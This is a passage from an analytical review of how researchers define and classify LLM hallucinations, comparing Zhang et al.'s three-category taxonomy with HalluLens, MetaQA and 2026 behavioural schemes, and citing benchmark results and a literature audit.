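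The example of a fact conflict has the opposite problem. A user asks whether an object that falls from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy as an object gains when lifted to that height. The model's answer is no, but it gives both energies as the same product of mass, gravity and height. The conclusion is false, as the annotators noted, but the response also contradicts itself. Since each response could have only one label, the count of nine may leave out self-contradictions that the annotators recorded as factual errors.

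The example of an input conflict is a user who asks how to make amphetamine and receives a description of the drug instead. This fits the survey's definition, but the reply comes close to the vague ones that Zhang and colleagues exclude. Ren's team narrowed the category further by including the phrase "the model does not answer the question" in the definition they gave the models. Zhang and colleagues' main example of an input conflict was a summary that answers the request but gets a name wrong, and a model that applied the phrase literally would not classify that summary as an input conflict.

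Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) make a larger change in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*. They cite the survey for the three categories but define a context conflict as output that contradicts "the contextual information provided by the user". This is closer to Huang et al.'s use of "context" than to the survey's, and it overlaps with the paper's own definition of input conflicts, which includes contradicting the material supplied with a task. It also leaves no clear category for a model that contradicts itself. Yet they keep the survey's explanation that such errors arise when the model loses track in long conversations, which fits self-contradiction better than it fits the new definition.

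The change did not affect the results, because Yang and colleagues studied only factual errors. Their method, MetaQA, prompts a model to rewrite its answer as several paraphrases and several negations, then uses the same model to judge whether each one is true. If the model labels a paraphrase false or a negation true, the original answer is suspect. On Mistral-7B, MetaQA reached an average F1 score of 0.435, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares repeated answers to the same question.

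MetaQA therefore looks for fact-conflicting hallucinations without consulting any record of the facts. It relies on the model being inconsistent when it is wrong, so it would miss a false answer that the model repeats through every rewording. The survey's term "fact-conflicting" refers only to what an error conflicts with, so it covers such errors however they are detected.

### Later surveys

Two later surveys are organized around the life cycle of a model, as Zhang et al.'s is. Both cite Zhang et al., but neither credits them with the arrangement. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) trace causes through six stages: data collection, model architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. They mention Zhang et al.'s three categories in one sentence when reviewing earlier surveys, but base their own classification on the distinction between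 intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination and on Huang et al.'s scheme.

Alansari and Luqman's examples show the drawback of that choice. They call it an intrinsic hallucination when a model names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, thereby treating the correct answer as the source. If a model correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, they call the addition an extrinsic hallucination, even though they say it may be true. Zhang et al.'s scheme would not count a true addition of this kind as a hallucination, because it would conflict with nothing.

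In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) use three stages (data, training and inference), which are closer to Huang et al.'s divisions than to Zhang et al.'s four. They write that they developed their taxonomy from patterns across the literature rather than adopting it from any single earlier framework. Developers already describe their work in stages like these, so the resemblance to Zhang et al. is weak evidence of influence.

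Lamba and colleagues also compare earlier surveys on thirteen aspects and credit Zhang et al. with covering six, which are causes and mitigation at each of the three stages. They don't credit it with covering prevention, which they define as changing data or training so that fewer hallucinations arise. The score is too low by that definition, because many of the remedies Zhang et al. describe for pre-training and fine-tuning are changes of this kind.

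## Objections to the taxonomy and the authors' revision

Lamba and colleagues found gaps in the survey's coverage. In HalluLens, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology first released in April 2025, Bang and colleagues reject part of the survey's definition of hallucination. Three of them, Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung, also co-wrote the older survey by Ji et al., so HalluLens is partly a defence of their own earlier scheme, although they changed it considerably.

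### False but not hallucinated

Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or input. They treat factuality as a separate property, which is whether a statement is correct according to an established outside source. People may disagree about which source to use. Bang and colleagues argue that an evaluator doesn't need such a source to judge hallucination and only has to compare the output with the training data or input.

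They add that hallucination and poor factuality need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain will hallucinate less, but declining does not add to its knowledge. Retrieval improves factuality by supplying facts the model lacked. They conclude that researchers should measure hallucination and factuality separately, and that Zhang et al. and Huang et al. conflate them by checking output against world knowledge. They also say both surveys overlook extrinsic hallucination, which they redefine as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

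Their main example is a question about where the latest Summer Olympics were held. As of December 2024, the correct answer was Paris. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers Tokyo, which is false but agrees with its training data, so they count the answer as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, the answer Paris is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

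The table compares their verdicts with the survey's. The last column follows from the definitions in the 2025 journal version, not from HalluLens.

| Output | Bang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model with old training data says the latest Games were in Tokyo | Not a hallucination | Fact-conflicting |
| A model says the latest Games were in Cape Town, which has never hosted them | Extrinsic | Fact-conflicting |
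| A model describes a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist | Extrinsic | Fact-conflicting |
| A model answers "Paris" when the supplied document says Mars | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting |

The survey's definitions cover both the Cape Town and bookstore examples, so the claim that it overlooks extrinsic hallucination is too strong. However, the survey has no way to separate these inventions from falsehoods that the model learned in training.

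That difference also matters when a model repeats a myth from the web. Zhang and colleagues count the myth as a hallucination, but HalluLens does not, because Bang and colleagues exclude any output that some part of the training data supports. They therefore regard TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, since a model that gets them wrong is often repeating what people wrote.

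### How well the objection holds up

Applying the HalluLens definition requires knowing what is in the training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have been trained on it. In one test, a language model writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. It writes new questions for each evaluation so that the tested models are unlikely to have seen them. A second model judges the answers, and both incorrect and unverifiable ones count as hallucinations because each question's source page contains the answer.

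GPT-4o declined to answer 4.13 per cent of the questions and hallucinated on 45.15 per cent of the rest. Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.77 per cent and hallucinated on 26.84 per cent of the rest. GPT-4o answered 52.59 per cent of all the questions correctly, and Llama 31.62 per cent. These results support counting refusals separately, since a model that refuses many questions can have a lower hallucination rate but give fewer useful answers.

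Bang and colleagues do not show that the test measures consistency with training data. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia but matches another page in the training data would count as a hallucination in the test, though not under the definition. This mismatch follows from the method, but the limitations section of their conference paper does not mention it. The test differs most clearly from a factuality benchmark in that its reference stays fixed. For long answers, Bang and colleagues deliberately exclude internet searches so that newer information does not count against the model. A factuality benchmark could do much the same by stating the date its answers apply to.

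Another of their tests avoids the problem by using questions about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". They reasoned that no training data could describe such things. On average, Llama 3.1 405B treated them as real in 6.88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 42.31 per cent and Mistral 7B in 86.36 per cent. However, a description of a nonexistent animal also conflicts with world knowledge, so this test cannot show which definition is better.

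The survey's concern with the practical damage done by factual errors suggests a reply to HalluLens, although Zhang and colleagues were not responding to it. In the Olympics example, a user who is told "Tokyo" is misled as much as one who is told "Cape Town", and is perhaps less likely to notice. Bang and colleagues could agree that this harm is a reason to measure outdated answers and still give them a different name and a different test, because they do not claim that such answers are harmless.

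The same example weakens the claim about remedies. Retrieval could correct both "Tokyo" and "Cape Town", and an answer noting that the model's information ended in 2023 could avoid both errors. Bang and colleagues themselves list questions that require up-to-date knowledge among the causes of extrinsic hallucination. The two problems sometimes need different remedies, but the remedies overlap too much to be the only basis for the distinction.

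Self-contradiction also has no clear place in HalluLens. The April 2025 preprint opens by saying that models can be inconsistent with "their own previous outputs", but neither of its two classes covers this, and Bang and colleagues dropped those words from the conference version. Earlier output could count as input, since a model processes its own text as it writes, but the preprint specifies input that the user provides. The response that confuses Adam Silver with David Stern is therefore easier to classify under the survey's scheme. Self-contradictions were rare, however, in the short chats that Ren and colleagues labelled.

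The other difficulty is that the classes overlap. Bang and colleagues count output that the input does not support as intrinsic hallucination, whereas Ji et al. had called it extrinsic. But Bang and colleagues' new definition of extrinsic hallucination also covers output that the input neither supports nor refutes, if it is inconsistent with the training data. An invented detail in a summary could therefore fit either class.

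HalluLens identifies a real distinction between a model that invents an answer and one that accurately repeats a bad source. Knowing which had happened would help a developer decide whether to clean the training data or train the model to admit ignorance. But the distinction is hard for outsiders to apply, and users can usually check the survey's criterion, whether the answer is factually correct, more easily.

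### The revised definition

The 2023 preprint defined a fact-conflicting hallucination as content "not faithful to established world knowledge", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues changed this to content "either inconsistent with established world knowledge or cannot be verified by it". They made the same change in the third and latest version of the preprint.

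The journal version acknowledges that researchers disagree about its addition of unverifiable content. Many argue that an unverifiable statement that fits common sense, such as an idea for a research paper, should not count as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues include all unverifiable content to have a "clear and actionable standard". They concede that hallucinations are not always harmful and that a research idea may draw on widely accepted understanding, and they invite further discussion.

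The rule has odd results. A proposal for an experiment makes no claim about what has already happened, so it may contain nothing to verify. Read literally, the rule would also cover predictions and invented characters in a story that a user requested, though Bang and colleagues do note that invention can be desirable in fiction. Annotators would also have to agree on what established knowledge can verify, which may be no easier than agreeing on what is false.

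The revision is also incomplete. The paragraph that explains the category still describes it as content that "contradicts established world knowledge", and a later passage distinguishes fact-conflicting answers from vague ones because the former directly contradict facts. The name "fact-conflicting" also fits the wider definition poorly, because a claim that nobody can check does not conflict with any known fact.

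The change does not resolve the HalluLens objection. Bang and colleagues wanted a narrower definition that excluded falsehoods learned in training, but Zhang and colleagues widened theirs and kept world knowledge as the reference source. Under the new wording, the Tokyo answer is still a fact-conflicting hallucination. The wording partly answers the complaint about extrinsic hallucination by making it clearer that the category includes inventions such as the Hong Kong bookstore, but it still groups them with learned errors.

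There is no sign that the change to the taxonomy was a reply to criticism. The journal version does not cite HalluLens or the survey by Huang and colleagues, though the change resembles that survey's category of factual fabrication. HalluLens is dated 25 April 2025, and the journal received the revised survey on 21 May, so there was little time to respond to it.

### Classifying errors by how the model behaves

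Two papers from 2026 instead classify an error by what happens when someone asks the question again, which requires no access to the training data. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) keeps the survey's three categories and divides only the fact-conflicting one. It separates transient hallucinations, where repeated sampling produces different answers, from stubborn ones, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time with high confidence. Methods that look for disagreement among repeated answers can catch transient hallucinations but miss stubborn ones.

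To detect stubborn errors, Liew and colleagues look inside the model. They hypothesise that a well-supported fact survives small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, whereas a memorised mistake depends on a more exact setting. Their method adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and compares two gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that further training on the answer would make to the parameters. If *g* is the gradient for the original question and *g*′ the one for the noisy version, the score is

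‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′))

The score is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes the gradient's direction. The score correlated strongly (0.855) with a direct measure of how sharply the model's training error rises around its current parameters. That measure was 2.5 times as large for stubborn errors as for facts, on average. The evidence supports the hypothesis, but the method requires access to the model's parameters, which companies often withhold.

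Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, posted in October, propose a test that needs only the model's answers and a known correct one. They reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. If the model answers a question incorrectly, they ask it again in different words, with different instructions and with different settings for choosing tokens, but without adding hints. The results determine the label:

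- *Semantic illusion*: at least one version of the question produces the correct answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version produces the correct answer, but the model expresses uncertainty in response to at least one.
- *Confabulation*: the model gives a wrong answer to every version without expressing uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

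Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases of each question and found that the labels became fairly stable after about ten. They call the confabulation rate an upper bound, because one more paraphrase might produce the right answer. The labels also depend heavily on the instructions. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 36 per cent of the errors were confabulations, 62 per cent semantic illusions and 2 per cent expressed uncertainty. When they added one instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent.

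The labels describe how a model handles a question across many attempts, so they can misdescribe the response a user actually received. Suppose a model confidently gives a user the wrong answer but says "I don't know" when a researcher uses the extra instruction. If it never gets the answer right, the label is expressed uncertainty, and the error no longer counts as a hallucination. Yet the user saw only the confident mistake, the kind Kim and colleagues consider most dangerous.

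### What the field has been measuring

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the papers by definition:

| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| Confident error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied source | 19 | 21% |
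| Output inconsistent within one response | 4 | 4% |

The last two rows roughly match input-conflicting and context-conflicting hallucination, so the audit supports the survey's observation that most research concerns factual errors. It also shows that little work has dealt with self-contradiction. The audit has no category for inconsistency with training data, and it lists HalluLens under "any factual error", a definition that Bang and colleagues reject.

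In a survey of 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. When asked which dimensions mattered most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it. That distinction is closer to the concern behind HalluLens than to the three categories in "Siren's Song", although the sample is small.

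Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used factual questions without supplied documents and reported three main findings:

- *Correction works much better on semantic illusions.* Without the "I don't know" instruction, methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of confabulations.
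- *Detectors respond most to expressed uncertainty.* On a scale from 0 to 1, seven uncertainty-based detectors gave it an average hallucination score of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. With the "I don't know" instruction included, they missed about half of the remaining confabulations.
- *Different signals suit different errors.* Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read a model's internal states did best on confabulations, while those that compare repeated answers were best at correcting semantic illusions.

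The miss rate for the remaining confabulations averaged 50.4 per cent, but its standard deviation across methods was 33.5 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one detector. The first finding may also seem circular, since confabulations are by definition errors that rephrasing does not fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears in methods that do not use paraphrases. The finding is therefore not strictly circular, but the labels may still largely measure difficulty, since a question that a model sometimes gets right is probably easier to correct by any method.

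### Whether behaviour can replace the three categories

The two behavioural schemes divide errors differently. The table applies them to the question about Afonso II's mother, using invented patterns of answers. The survey would class every wrong name as fact-conflicting.

| Pattern of answers | Liew and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong name in every wording | Stubborn | Confabulation |
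| Various wrong names, never the right one | Transient | Confabulation |
| The same wrong name whenever the original wording is used, but the right name in another wording | Stubborn | Semantic illusion |

The schemes also differ on how a model behaves when it lacks knowledge. Liew and colleagues say that a model without the relevant knowledge tends to give varying answers, and they attribute persistent errors to memorised mistakes. Kim and colleagues attribute confabulation to absent or inaccessible knowledge, whether or not the wrong answers vary. Neither label is enough to establish what was in the training data, so neither fully supplies the distinction that HalluLens calls for.

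Kim and colleagues' split into stubborn and transient errors subdivides the survey's third category. In principle, the split could apply to all three, because rephrasing a request might also correct a changed name in a summary or a contradiction in a long answer. However, they tested only factual questions, so it is unknown whether the same pattern holds for the other two categories.

Their test also requires a known correct answer, which they took from existing benchmarks. The correct answer would depend on the document for a summary, and on real-world facts and the date for a question about the latest Olympics. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference source, as the survey's categories require, before they can tell whether rephrasing corrects an error.
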